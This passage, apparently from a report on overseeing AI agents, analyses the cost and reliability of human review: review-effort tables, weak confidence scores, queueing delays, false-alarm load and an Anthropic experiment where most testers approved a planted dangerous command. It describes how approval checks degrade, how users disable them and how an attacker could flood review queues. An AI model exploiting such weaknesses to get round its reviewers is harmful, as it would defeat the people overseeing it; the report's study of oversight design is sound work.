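| Does the task only | 100% | 9.7 s | 20 of 20 combinations |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 11.9 s | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 44% | 22.1 s | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool required full review because reviewers couldn't tell from its output where to start. Citations and confidence scores roughly halved the review work. Self-checking reduced it a little further but took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and didn't measurably improve accuracy.

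Ahuja reports that only the self-checking tool broke the error limit, but the table shows that it did so in four combinations and that the tool with citations and confidence did so in three. Even with hindsight, a reviewer would have needed to check 47 per cent of the self-checking tool's output to meet the limit, so the 44 per cent figure probably reflects too little review.

The confidence scores were weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1, they got 0.63 and 0.65, below Ahuja's own standard of 0.70. On summaries of real company filings, the average was 0.52. Most of the other documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a company would probably have to review more outputs than these figures suggest.

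### Queues and tired reviewers

People are often the most expensive part of the process. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent at a bank, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for AI model usage charges. The estimate excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, so oversight's share of total running costs is lower. McKinsey doesn't publish the data behind the estimate.

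McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs in a related job, opening accounts for new customers. If the cost shares are similar for that job, reviewing every run would raise the variable cost about fivefold.

Reviews also cause more delay when reviewers are busy. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats requests for approval as a queue. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per request on average, and arrivals and review times vary randomly. The average wait in hours before a review starts is *λ*/(*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)), where *λ* is the number of requests per hour and *μ* is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, here 12.

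| Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

At 11 requests per hour, a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 55 minutes to just over one minute. A team that plans to keep its reviewers busy all the time will therefore have very long queues.

If each minute of waiting costs $2, the threshold in the first example rises from about $4,100 with a five-minute wait to about $10,400 with a 55-minute wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies this kind of problem, in which the cost of asking an expert depends on how many cases are already waiting. But allowing riskier actions whenever the queue is long would give an attacker a reason to flood it.

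*SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. The team can also add reviewers, send them fewer requests or prohibit that type of action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing less important agents when requests exceed the limit.

Even a low false-alarm rate can fill reviewers' queue with harmless actions. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a screen catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers will receive about 109 requests, only nine of them for dangerous actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the screen's settings with the reviewers' capacity in mind. It cites a 2025 experiment in which about 15 per cent more problems were detected when people reviewed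 selected cases than when they oversaw everything, at the same false-alarm rate.

Reviewers who see too many requests also pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier account. This high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe and users still reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes.

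Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

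Having the testers review what the automated check had passed would have added little, because they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. However, the testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic, which built the automated check, also has an interest in showing that it works. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

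Frequent approval requests also lead users to weaken the selector. As of June 2026, about 48 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that in practice let it run almost any code without approval. Auto mode ignores these rules.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. For example, suppose ten of 500 daily actions are dangerous, and a screen picks out 50 actions that include eight of the ten. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions in a list of 50 will stop about six. If the same reviewer must check all 500 and catches only 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, they will stop two.

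The team can measure this decline by occasionally adding a known bad output to the queue and recording whether the reviewer rejects it, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. The share rejected is an estimate of *d* under real working conditions. If *d* falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the minimum loss that justifies the $50 check doubles to about $7,000. Outputs with potential losses between about $3,500 and $7,000 are then no longer worth sending to that reviewer unless the workload comes down.
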